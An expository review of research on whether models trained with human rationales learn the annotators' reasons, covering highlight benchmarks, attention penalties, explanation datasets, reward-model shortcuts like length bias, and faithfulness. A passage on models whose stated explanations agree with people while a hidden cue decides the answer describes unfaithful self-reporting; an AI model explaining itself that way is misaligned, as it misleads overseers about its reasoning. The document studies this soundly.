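# Checking whether models learn the reasons people write into training data

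## What rationales are and how a model can learn without them

Machine-learning systems that imitate human judgment usually learn from labels. An annotator reads an example and labels it with a verdict, such as whether a film review is positive or which of two answers is better. A rationale is a reason the annotator records for that label. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) proposed collecting rationales to reduce the money spent on labelled examples. Annotators must already find reasons in order to choose a label, and a program that has those reasons might need fewer examples.

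*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human explanations. Researchers have since used such explanations as extra training signal, to train systems that explain their own predictions, and as a standard for grading those systems' explanations. These uses leave open whether a model trained on the data comes to rely on the reasons people recorded or reaches the same labels from some other feature of the input. A cue is any feature a model uses to reach its answer, whether or not an annotator named it.

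### Four forms of human reasons

Highlights are the simplest form of rationale. Zaidan and his co-authors asked annotators to mark the words in film reviews that would tell someone whether to see the film, such as "the romance was enchanting" in a positive review and "don't go see this movie" in a negative one. A highlight can be enough to support the label without covering all the evidence. When a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and then refuses to waste more words on it, the first phrase is enough to show that the review is negative, but the refusal is also evidence. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that typical instructions encourage annotators to mark enough evidence but don't ask for all of it.

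A written explanation can add knowledge that isn't in the input. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected explanations for a task in which the annotator decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, a white race dog runs on a track in the first sentence and around his yard in the second. The label is "contradiction", and the explanation reads: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

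In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had people give step labels to a model's worked mathematics solutions, marking each line as positive, negative or neutral. One problem is to find the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. In the solution, the numerator is x and the denominator is 3x − 7, which leads to 5x = 6x − 14, so x is 14. If that line had been 5x = 6x − 7, a careful labeller would have marked it negative. The label is a thin sort of reason because it shows where the mistake is without explaining it.

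Comments on preferences accompany a choice between two answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of over 40,000 such choices, for which annotators rated how much better one answer was than the other and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a comment. Two answers list the causes of the French Revolution, and the human commenter prefers the first because the second contains historical inaccuracies, such as blaming the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI.

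### How reasons enter training

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) sorts the methods by where the explanation goes. It describes training as a search for the model parameters θ that maximise p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ), where X is what the model reads, Y is what it must produce, and p(θ) is a weighting that favours some models over others. An explanation can go into X, Y or p(θ).

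If the explanation goes into X, the model receives it together with the example. But nobody will have written explanations for the new examples a finished system meets. Including explanations can also make the results look better than they should, because free-form explanations tend to reveal the label, as the remark about the race track nearly does. A model that gets the label from the explanation has learned little about dogs or yards.

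If the explanation goes into Y, the model has to write it as well as a label. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) asked in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* whether such training helps models solve tasks for the right reasons. There is reason to doubt that it does, because the earlier studies that Hase and Bansal reviewed had found no gain in accuracy from using explanations this way. Hase and Bansal thought it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without changing how it handled the task.

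Constraints go in the third place, p(θ). For each highlighted phrase, Zaidan and colleagues made a copy of the review with the phrase deleted, and required the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy. Their classifier gave each word a weight. For a positive review x, its copy v and weights w, the requirement is w·x − w·v ≥ μ, where μ is a margin they set in advance. The method allows some violations but penalizes them. Unlike the other two routes, this one acts directly on what the classifier uses. It makes the highlighted words count but does not stop other words from counting too.

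In a more recent method, the model writes out its reasons and its verdict, a second language model compares those reasons with the human ones, and the model gets a higher reward for a good match. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) both train models on human comments this way. Researchers usually use step labels to train a process reward model, which learns to predict the label of each step and then scores new solutions.

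### Reward models and what they optimise

A reward model is trained to score answers as people would. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) sets out the standard version, in which the model gives each answer a single number r. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that turns any difference into a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the recorded choices. That expression includes the two scores and which answer was chosen, but no term for why the person chose it.

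Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such scores to train a language model. Developers first train the model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers score higher. Best-of-N uses the same scores but skips this adjustment. It samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods make whatever the reward model scores highly more common in the answers people see, including anything it scores highly by mistake.

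Some reward models, known as generative reward models, write out reasons before they give a verdict. Developers can still use outcome-only training, which rewards a correct verdict regardless of the reasons given. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that this suits mathematics better than preferences, because a wrong argument rarely produces the right number, but random guessing between two answers is right half the time. Lightman and colleagues point out that even in mathematics, some solutions reach the correct answer through incorrect reasoning, and that a grader who checks only the answer will pass them.

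### Why labels do not fix the reasons

A model can match most labels without learning the reason behind them. Suppose a company collects 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one accurate and one inaccurate answer. The annotators care only about accuracy, so they always choose the accurate one. In 950 of the pairs, the accurate answer is also the longer one. A rule that always picks the longer answer is right on 95 percent of these pairs, but on only 50 percent of a test set where length and accuracy are unrelated. A rule that picks the accurate answer is right on 100 percent of both.

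Training will sometimes find the accuracy rule, because that rule is right 100 percent of the time and the length rule only 95 percent. But a reward model can remove most of the loss given above by using length alone. If it responds to nothing else, it does best by scoring the longer answer about 2.9 points higher, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. Its average loss is then 0.20, compared with 0.69 for pure guessing, a reduction of about 71 percent. Length is also easy to detect, whereas checking accuracy takes knowledge of the subject.

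Most of the remaining loss comes from the 50 pairs in which the shorter answer won, and a large model can memorise 50 pairs. The rule "pick the longer answer, except in these 50 cases" scores 1,000 out of 1,000, so the training labels can't distinguish it from the accuracy rule. An ordinary test wouldn't expose it either, because it would still score about 95 percent on fresh pairs from the same source. Its score falls to 50 percent only on the test set in which length doesn't predict accuracy.

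In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call rules of this kind shortcuts. Such rules do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. For questions about reasons, it is more convenient to use "shortcut" for the cue the rule depends on, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a reason for it. Length is a realistic example, since Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases of preference data, along with formatting habits and flattery of the user.

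Adding comments might not have helped. Suppose the annotators had written "the other answer contains a factual error" beside each of their 1,000 choices. A model trained to produce this comment could still choose by length and then add the comment, which fits whichever answer it picks. More specific comments would make this harder, because the model would have to find the error, but it could still choose by length first and look for the error afterwards.

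### Three places where a mismatch can arise

An annotator's written rationale may not match the actual reason for their decision, the rationale a model states may not match what the annotator wrote, and the cue the model relies on may not match the rationale it states.

The annotator's written reason may not be the real one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes human explanations as stories people produce after the fact to justify what they did. An annotator might like an answer because it is long and sounds confident, and then write that it is "more thorough". In that case, a model that learned to favour length has learned the annotator's actual criterion, and the comment is misleading.

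Honest annotators also leave things out. The guidelines for the film reviews asked for enough highlights to be convincing and allowed people to skim. The preference comments were limited to fifty words, which is not much for a long piece of code. A highlight also doesn't always show what the reason was. Zaidan and colleagues found four phrases that one annotator had marked as support for a positive verdict and another had partly marked as support for a negative one. One began, "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

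The second gap is between the written reason and the model's stated reason. Agreement is how closely the two match. In the French Revolution example, the model picks the same answer as the human, but the reasons have no agreement because the model's stated reason is better structure, and it rates both answers as factually correct.

The third gap is between the reason the model states and the cue it uses. The usual reference on faithfulness, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), traces the term to work from 1985 and defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. It distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers commonly measure plausibility by how well an explanation agrees with recorded human reasons. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019),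 a benchmark built on human highlights, notes that a match with the human rationale does not establish that the model relied on it.

Either property can hold without the other. The model that chooses by length but writes "the other answer contains a factual error" agrees with the annotators every time, though its stated reason played no part in the choice. If it wrote "this one is longer" instead, it would be perfectly faithful but agree with none of them. Jacovi and Goldberg give a less artificial example of the first case, in which one component makes a decision and another, trained on human explanations, then writes a justification for it. The justification may be excellent, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the decision was made.

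Agreement without faithfulness seems the more worrying of the two failures because it looks like success, while a model whose explanation shows that it counts words is easy to catch. Training may also push models towards agreement without faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that the objectives of RLHF could conflict with faithful explanation. That is a conjecture, but it makes sense, because raters can tell whether an explanation convinces them but not what produced the answer.

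For the same reason, asking people to judge faithfulness does not work. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, someone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers have to change something and watch the output. In the invented case, they could pad the inaccurate answer with harmless sentences until it is the longer one. If the verdict flips while the stated reason is still "a factual error", that reason did not decide the verdict. With a real model, nobody has a complete list of the cues to try, so a passed test rules out only the cues it covered. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary with the task and even with the input. The available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results for the same explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis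 from November 2026, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

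## Highlighted evidence in text classification

Zaidan and colleagues judged highlights by whether they made a classifier more accurate. One of the team marked evidence in 1,800 film reviews, typically eight or nine phrases per review. The classifier treated each review as an unordered set of words. After training on the labels of 1,600 reviews, it classified 88.5 percent of unseen reviews correctly. Accuracy rose to 92.2 percent when training also required the classifier to be less confident whenever a highlighted phrase was missing. With highlights on only half of the training reviews, accuracy was 91.7 percent, so half the highlighting gave most of the improvement.

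The team also trained ordinary classifiers on altered reviews. Deleting the highlighted phrases lowered accuracy, as expected if those phrases carry much of the evidence. Deleting everything except the highlighted phrases lowered it even more, so the rest of a review evidently contains useful patterns too. Some will be real evidence that the annotator skipped, and some may be shortcuts, such as the name of a director whose films reviewers usually dislike. A gain in accuracy on more reviews from the same website doesn't show which kind of pattern a classifier has learned.

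### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

ERASER, by DeYoung and colleagues, made more direct comparisons possible by putting seven datasets with human highlights into a common format. The texts range from the sentence pairs of e-SNLI to full articles about clinical trials, and the tasks include judging film reviews, checking claims against Wikipedia and answering questions about a passage. Annotators agreed fairly well about what to highlight, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.62 and 0.85 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) on the six datasets that had agreement figures.

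The benchmark also came with two measures of how much a model depends on a set of highlighted words. Let m(x) be the probability the model gives its chosen label when it reads the full text x. Let m(r) be the probability it gives the same label when it reads only the highlighted words r, and m(x∖r) the probability when it reads everything else. Then:

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

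Confusingly, good highlights have a low score on the first measure and a high score on the second. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, turned the first one round and kept both between 0 and 1:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, m(x) − m(r))

comprehensiveness = max(0, m(x) − m(x∖r))

Higher is better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness in these versions, which the rest of this section uses unless noted. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 that a review is positive. It gives 0.80 when it sees only the highlighted words and 0.70 when it sees only the others. Sufficiency is 1 − (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.90, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. The probability stays fairly high whichever set of words the model sees. A review that repeats the same point would produce this pattern, and so would a model that relies on something the annotator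 didn't mark.

### How human highlights score

DeYoung's team designed the measures for highlights that a model produces. In six datasets, Carton and his co-authors applied them to the human highlights that researchers had been using as the gold standard. The table's last column gives their overall judgement of how well the highlights supported accurate predictions by a model, based on tests described below.

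| Dataset | Question for the model | Share of text highlighted | Complete by design? | Value for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Does this Wikipedia comment contain a personal attack? | 19.1% | Yes | Poor |
| SST | Is this snippet of a film review positive? | 34.6% | Yes | Poor |
| Movie | Is this full film review positive? | 11.3% | No | Strong |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a passage true? | 22.9% | Yes | Strong |
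| FEVER | Does this passage support or refute a claim? | 24.0% | No | Strong |
| E-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 25.2% | Yes | Mixed |

They trained four kinds of model on each dataset. The most accurate was RoBERTa, a language model with about 117 million parameters. For RoBERTa, human highlights had a sufficiency of 0.77 on E-SNLI and about 0.85 on both MultiRC and SST. Comprehensiveness ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 across the six datasets, so the model often kept much of its confidence after every highlighted word was removed.

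On five of the six datasets, human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler models. This is partly because a model with little confidence in its answer can't lose much confidence when most of the text is removed. Carton and his co-authors therefore measured the model's confidence on a blank input and used it to rescale both scores. If the model in the example above gives 0.50 on a blank input, only 0.40 of its confidence depends on the text. The highlights preserve 0.30 of that, so the rescaled sufficiency is 0.75. Removing them lowers its confidence by 0.20, so the rescaled comprehensiveness is 0.50. This correction removed the apparent advantage of the weaker models.

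The correction also explained a strange result on WikiAttack, where the highlights for polite comments had excellent sufficiency. These comments contain no attack to highlight, so their highlights are usually empty, and RoBERTa predicts "no attack" on empty input. After rescaling, the highlights were barely more informative than empty input. On FEVER, the correction evened out a gap in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims, which suggests that the gap came from the model's bias towards one answer.

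Other differences came from the texts. When Carton and colleagues removed highlighted words at random, a few at a time, sufficiency fell slowly on the three datasets where the task is to classify a single text. Those highlights are repetitive, since a hostile review tends to be hostile throughout. Sufficiency fell faster on the three datasets where the task is to compare a text with a question or claim, apparently because the highlighted words depend on one another. With only six datasets, the team could not separate the effect of the task from that of the annotators' instructions.

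Sufficiency can be low for different reasons. For a FEVER claim about the year the album *No Way Out* appeared, it was 0.005 because the annotator marked the release date but not the title. In an E-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in the first sentence and is "laying down" on it in the second. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying", which is all a person needs to see the contradiction. Comprehensiveness was 0.999, meaning the model's prediction collapsed without those two words, but sufficiency was only 0.002 because the model could not make the prediction from them alone.

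### Incomplete highlights and unnatural inputs

A low score does not prove that a model has the wrong reason. The annotator may have left out evidence, or the model may be reacting badly to a string of disconnected words, a kind of input that was not in its training data.

More thorough annotation can fix incomplete highlights, and DeYoung's team collected complete ones for the film reviews in its test set and for parts of two other datasets. But incompleteness can't explain everything, because in the 2020 study the Movie highlights were incomplete and still had the second-highest comprehensiveness for RoBERTa before rescaling.

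To address the second problem, Carton and his co-authors retrained the model on highlighted text alone, so that such text was no longer unfamiliar. This improved accuracy on highlighted text for four of the six datasets, with a large gain on E-SNLI. On three of those four, the retrained model was more accurate than a model trained and tested on full texts. Sufficiency was almost the same for MultiRC and SST, even though the original model's accuracy rose on MultiRC and fell on SST when it read only highlights.

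In a follow-up study, *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) tested BERT, a similar model. Showing it only the highlights raised its accuracy on MultiRC from 68.1 to 73.9 percent, but lowered it from 90.2 to 89.4 percent on FEVER and from 89.7 to 73.9 percent on E-SNLI. When they trained the model on both full and highlighted texts, its accuracy on E-SNLI highlights rose to nearly 100 percent.

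The drop on E-SNLI vanished once the model was used to cut-down text, but this is weak evidence for the objection because the E-SNLI highlights give away the label. Annotators could mark words only in the second sentence when the answer was "neither", but had to mark words in both sentences for a contradiction. A model trained on highlights can learn this pattern and ignore what the words mean. Carton and colleagues conclude that the original model gives too low an estimate of the highlights' value and the retrained one gives too high an estimate. For E-SNLI, the true figure would then lie between 74 and almost 100 percent, which is too wide a range to say much about how useful the highlights are.

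A more basic limitation is that retraining produces a different model, so it can show what information the highlights contain but not whether the original model used that information.

People understand fragments better than classifiers do, so they could judge the highlighted evidence instead. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) tests passages that two automatic methods picked out of decisions by the European Court of Human Rights. Experts read each whole decision, then judged whether the passages alone would let them conclude that a violation had occurred. They could look up a missing subject or definition in the nearby text. As the title indicates, they were not satisfied with the methods' choices. Their judgments measure how plausible the passages are to people, not how faithfully they reflect the model's reasoning.

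### Penalising reliance on unhighlighted words

Researchers have also tried to make models depend on the highlights, by adding a second term to the training loss:

L = L_task + λ · L_expl

L_task is the usual penalty for wrong labels. L_expl is a penalty for any mismatch between the human highlights and an estimate of how much each word matters to the model, and λ sets its weight. A common estimate is the model's attention in its last layer, meaning the weights with which that layer combines information from different words. One version of the penalty is the average absolute difference:

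L_expl = (1/n) · Σ |a_t − h_t|

Here n is the number of words, a_t is the attention on word t, and h_t is its target. If two words in a four-word text are highlighted, the targets are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. If the model's attention is 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, each value differs from its target by 0.3, so the penalty is 0.3. Moving attention to the highlighted words reduces the penalty.

*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) looked for a benefit on data from new sources, where shortcuts learned from the training data should stop working. For models trained on the short film snippets in SST, the penalty above made no significant difference on other SST snippets. But it raised accuracy from 90.7 to 92.2 percent on Amazon product reviews, from 92.1 to 94.8 percent on Yelp reviews, and from 89.8 to 96.2 percent on full-length film reviews. For sentence pairs, the best version of the penalty raised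 the score on a new source from 46.2 to 55.3. The same version lowered accuracy on full-length film reviews to 84.5 percent, so the results depend heavily on the choice of penalty.

In one comparison, the team replaced the highlights for individual snippets with general lists of sentiment words, and the gains on new sources were about as large. The gains therefore did not depend on what people had marked in each text, which is evidence against the models having learned the annotators' reasons.

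Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether the attention penalty makes a model rely on the highlighted words. They trained on SST with the penalty, then estimated each word's importance using several methods besides attention. On their scale, 100 means that every highlighted word ranks above every unhighlighted one. The penalty raised the score for last-layer attention from 35.6 to 78.6. But the score from DecompX, a method that follows each word's contribution through all the layers, was 57.8 with the penalty and 57.5 without it. The penalty changed attention in the last layer, but the model apparently went on using unhighlighted words in earlier layers.

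They then based the penalty on attention combined across all layers, which makes it harder to satisfy superficially, and required it to stay close to its lowest achievable value. The DecompX score rose to 81.3, so this model did seem to rely more on the highlighted words, but it performed worse at the task. The table gives average F1, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 100, over 15 training runs.

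| Test data | Labels only | Last-layer penalty | Strict penalty across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (training source) | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| Full-length film reviews | 91.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 |
| Yelp | 94.4 | 95.1 | 92.4 |
| IMDb | 91.2 | 91.9 | 89.2 |
| Amazon film and TV reviews | 83.9 | 84.1 | 81.4 |

The gains from the ordinary penalty were smaller than in the 2022 study, which averaged only three runs, and came largely from fewer runs doing badly on new data. This is useful, but Ferreira and colleagues found no sign that greater reliance on highlighted words caused it.

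I would not take the losses in the last column as evidence that human reasons are bad for models, however.

An algorithm, rather than an annotator, highlighted the SST snippets, using sentiment ratings that people had given to individual phrases. Carton's team had already found that a model does worse when it reads only those highlights, so making a model rely on them was likely to reduce its accuracy.

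*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) trains one component to pick out important words and another to classify the text. Its training loss includes the two ERASER measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and a term for how closely the chosen words match the human highlights. On a combined score for accuracy, faithfulness and match with human highlights, it beat the previous best method by 11 percent on e-SNLI and 3 percent on CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions.

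That score includes the measures the system trained on, and these are easy to inflate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that raised comprehensiveness on the clinical-trial articles from 0.13 to 0.61 while the classifier's F1 stayed at 58.2. The procedure even raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words, from 0.05 to 0.65. A high score is therefore no more reliable than a low one, at least when the developer had a reason to raise it.

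### Later studies and larger models

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, asked whether highlights that score well on sufficiency also help in training. They found no such link across six datasets and four models. An attention penalty helped BERT recognise arguments about unfamiliar topics, but the results varied with the task and the model. Sufficiency scores were similar whether they deleted the unhighlighted words or replaced them with a placeholder, although both methods produce unnatural inputs.

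They suggest that sufficiency mostly reflects the influence of the surrounding words. In one film snippet, the model was more confident in a positive label when given only "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the whole sentence, because the other words pushed its prediction toward negative.

Attention penalties remain in use. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trains a model's attention on annotators' highlights, then presents the words that get the most attention as the reason for each classification. Given what Ferreira's team found, a developer should check these reasons with a method that the training did not target.

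The models in the 2025 comparison have between 110 and 160 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Kamp and colleagues cite some work on larger models. Fayyaz and co-authors found in 2024 that, for large language models, estimates of each word's importance were more faithful and closer to human highlights than the explanations the models gave when prompted. Bhan and co-authors found in 2024 that adding such estimates to the prompt could improve models such as Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion parameters. The first study compares methods of explanation and the second uses machine-generated highlights, so neither establishes how far a large model's predictions depend on the words people would mark.

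## Written explanations for inference and commonsense questions

Written explanations can supply background facts that highlighted words leave out, so a model that learned from them might rely less on incidental patterns in wording. Researchers have tested this mainly on two large collections of human explanations, e-SNLI and ECQA.

### Two datasets and their shortcuts

e-SNLI adds explanations to SNLI, a set of about 549,000 training pairs of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence is about a couple playing in the tide with their young son, and the second is about the family sitting down for dinner. The label is "contradiction", and the annotator explained that the family can't be doing both at the same time.

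ECQA, which Aggarwal and colleagues released in 2021, adds written explanations to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with 7,598 for training. One question asks where you would get a dog if you do not have one, and the options are a pet store, outside, a neighbour's house, a park and a rug. The positive explanation supports the right answer, a pet store, on the grounds that pet stores sell animals. The negative explanation gives reasons against the other options, for example that a dog at the neighbour's house is already the neighbour's pet. A third version combines the two in one paragraph.

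Ross and colleagues searched both training sets for features that occur with a particular answer more often than chance would explain, and found 3,496 in SNLI and 43 in CommonsenseQA. The strongest in SNLI was word overlap. When at least 80 percent of the words in the second sentence also appear in the first, the label tends to be entailment, meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. The words "sleeping", "nobody" and "cat" go with contradiction, and "outdoors" goes with entailment. Annotators wrote SNLI's second sentences to fit a given label, and saying that somebody is asleep is an easy way to contradict a description of almost any busy scene.

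The CommonsenseQA shortcuts are much weaker. The strongest, the word "fountain" in an answer option, has a z-score (a measure of how far a pattern departs from chance) of 3.5, compared with 140 for word overlap in SNLI. The cut-off was 2, so some of the 43 shortcuts are probably coincidences.

### Training models to write explanations

Ross and colleagues compared models trained to produce only the label with models trained to produce the label and then an explanation. They used two sizes from each of three language model families (T5, BART and GPT-2), with 140 to 774 million parameters. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples for SNLI and from 1,000 to 7,598 for CommonsenseQA. Because chance greatly affects how such models turn out, the team repeated each comparison five times on SNLI and ten times on CommonsenseQA, training over 700 models in all.

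The main test used items on which the shortcuts fail. For example, a pair of sentences with high word overlap counts as hard if its label is "contradiction" and no other known feature points to that label. This left 333 hard items for SNLI and 372 for CommonsenseQA. The team also used small sets of easy items, on which the shortcuts give the right answer, because a model that relies on shortcuts should do much better on these than on the hard items. For SNLI, the team added two test sets by other researchers: HANS, which targets word overlap and similar surface patterns, and CAD, in which people had edited sentences to change the label.

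On SNLI, explanations made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust when there was little training data. With more data, all of these models except BART-large did worse on the hard items than models trained on labels alone. Both T5 models did worse on HANS at every training set size. On CommonsenseQA, the larger BART and GPT-2 models generally improved, while the smaller ones and T5 tended to do worse when trained on all 7,598 questions. Most of the gains on hard CommonsenseQA questions were no bigger than their standard errors.

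Larger models usually benefited more than smaller ones of the same family. Current models are far larger and might benefit even more, but two sizes per family are too few to project the trend that far. Ordinary test accuracy predicted robustness only imperfectly, with correlations as low as 0.5 between it and the robustness measures.

### What the shuffled explanations show

Explanations might help simply because having to write any extra text, even text unrelated to the example, stops a model from fitting the labels too closely. Ross and colleagues tested this by shuffling the explanations in the training data, so that each example came with another example's explanation. The table gives accuracy on the hard SNLI items after training on 1,000 examples, with standard errors over five runs.

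| Model | Labels only | Change with real explanations | Change with shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 73.82% | +2.04 ± 0.91 | −2.51 ± 1.60 |
| BART-base | 56.86% | +1.41 ± 0.46 | −4.40 ± 1.52 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47.59% | +3.61 ± 2.16 | 0.00 ± 3.09 |
| T5-large | 75.45% | −0.42 ± 1.11 | −2.62 ± 1.25 |

For BART-large, the difference between real and shuffled explanations is 4.55 points, or about two and a half standard errors if the runs are independent. The gain of 2.04 points is only seven of the 333 items. The evidence from CAD is firmer, since real explanations raised BART-large's accuracy by 1.75 ± 0.34 points and shuffled ones lowered it by 2.11 ± 0.45. HANS showed no such pattern, but the models scored close to 50 percent on it whatever their training, about what guessing would achieve.

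So the content of an explanation matters, at least for BART, but the model may not have learned the reason. A real explanation of the dinner example repeats the words "family", "tide" and "dinner", while a shuffled one is about something else. Learning which words belong together could help a model even if it hasn't learned why the two scenes are incompatible.

Results for the three kinds of ECQA explanation give some support to this suspicion. With 1,000 training examples, positive explanations raised BART-large's accuracy on hard questions by 2.2 points, combined ones lowered it by 1.7, and negative ones lowered it by 3.7. The losses remained when the team cut the longer explanations to the maximum length of the positive ones. A negative explanation can give sound reasons for rejecting a wrong answer, such as a park or a rug, but many of its words are about that wrong answer. Ross and colleagues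 suggest that explanations help more when their topic is closer to the right answer. GPT-2 medium, however, gained most from the combined explanations.

These experiments are also limited as evidence about reasons because all the models wrote the label before the explanation. The team chose this order because earlier work had found it more accurate. A language model of this kind produces its output in order, so the explanation, however good, could not affect the answer. Any benefit from explanations had to come from training, which adjusts the same parameters for both parts of the output.

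### A task designed to need explanations

Hase and Bansal put explanations in the input instead. A second model, the retriever, searched the training data for explanations of other examples that might help the model classify the current one. They left out the current example's own explanation because it might reveal the label.

They first built an artificial task in which explanations should help. Each example is a list of 20 numbers, and the label depends on which of two numbers appears more often. One list begins with 962 and 1, and its explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). The 1 means that the first pair, 80 and 40, matters, so the label is 1 if the list contains more 80s than 40s. If the second number were 2, the label would depend on the 17s and 27s instead. The training data had 500 different opening numbers, with ten lists for each, and all ten shared an explanation.

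Without explanations, accuracy stayed below 65 percent. With retrieved explanations it rose above 95 percent, and the best versions reached 98. Giving the model 50,000 examples without explanations, ten times as many, brought it only to 87 percent. From these and related experiments, Hase and Bansal derived six preconditions for the method to work:

1. The model can work out something it needs more easily from the example and an explanation together than from the example alone.
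2. Some easily computed feature links a new example to the right explanations. In the artificial task this is the opening number, and removing it cut accuracy from 98.6 to 54.7 percent.
3. An explanation written for one example is relevant to others.
4. The model knows how to interpret the explanations, or can learn this from the data.
5. The classifier is reasonably good before the retriever's training starts.
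6. The retriever is reasonably good before the classifier's training starts.

Retrieving explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on real data. With the full e-SNLI training set, accuracy was 91.06 percent without retrieved explanations and 91.41 percent with them, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was ±0.79 percentage points. The result was the same with smaller training sets and on two other datasets, SemEval and TACRED, where the task is to identify how two things in a sentence are related.

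Hase and Bansal concluded that at least one precondition must fail on these datasets, but they could not tell which. The third is an obvious candidate for e-SNLI, because the fact that a family can't play in the tide and eat dinner at the same time hardly helps a model classify a pair of sentences about a guitar. The first may fail as well, because a pretrained language model has probably already learned that fact.

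In one experiment on the artificial task, the relevant pair of numbers and the irrelevant pair always gave the same answer in the training data, so counting the wrong pair was a perfect shortcut. The model received the correct explanation for every example, but it scored only about 75 percent on test data where the two pairs agreed half the time. A rule that answers 1 whenever either pair gives that answer would get the same score, since it is always right when the pairs agree and right half the time when they don't.

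Giving the model only the relevant pair didn't help. Surprisingly, this was true even when the two pairs were unrelated in training. The only arrangement that worked combined the full explanation with unrelated pairs, and it reached over 99 percent accuracy. A person would take two extra numbers at the end of a list as an instruction to count them, but Hase and Bansal point out that the model treated them as just more numbers.

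This result is discouraging because developers most need explanations when the labels alone can't separate the reason from the shortcut. But it comes from RoBERTa, which had never seen explanations in this format. Hase and Bansal expected models to learn to interpret ordinary written explanations during pretraining, as GPT-3 had learned to follow descriptions of unfamiliar tasks. A current model told in English to count the 80s and the 40s would presumably do so.

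### Explanations that give away the answer

Explanations can also raise accuracy by giving away the answer. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) gave people an ECQA explanation and the answer options but not the question. People still picked the right answer in 78 of 100 cases. With explanations from CoS-E, an older set for the same kind of question, they did so in 43 of 100.

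A T5 model that read only the question and the options scored 57.0 percent. A model trained with only 5 percent of the explanations, which also read the ECQA explanation at test time, scored 93.9 percent. Part of the gain came from sentence order. ECQA explanations always deal with the correct option first, so a model can find the answer by picking the first option mentioned. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the test explanations, the score fell to 76.7 percent.

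Shuffling the training explanations as well removes the cue, but the explanations still mention the right answer approvingly, and accuracy recovered to 86.4 percent. A model trained with explanations may learn little about the questions themselves. One that had seen an unshuffled explanation with every training question scored 31.4 percent when tested without explanations, far below the 57.0 percent scored by a model that had never seen any.

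The team sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand to find out whether explanations can help without leaking the answer. Only 59 gave background knowledge without revealing the answer. In one example, the question is what would not be true of a basketball with a hole in it, the right option is "full of air", and the explanation is that air cannot stay in an object with a hole. On these 59 questions, training with 5 percent of the explanations raised accuracy from 40.7 to 59.9 percent.

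That comparison overstates the benefit of the explanations. The model that scored 40.7 percent had not trained on explanations but had to read them at test time, which lowered its accuracy on the whole test set from 57.0 to 46.1 percent. Some of the gain therefore likely comes from familiarity with the format.

QuaRTz, a dataset of questions about physical and other relationships, allows a fairer test because each question comes with a general statement that does not reveal the correct option. One such statement is that a given volume of a denser substance is heavier. Sun and colleagues report 70.9 percent accuracy for a model given only the questions and 81.5 percent for one that trained on all the statements and read them at test time. This improvement is better evidence that a model can use the knowledge in an explanation.

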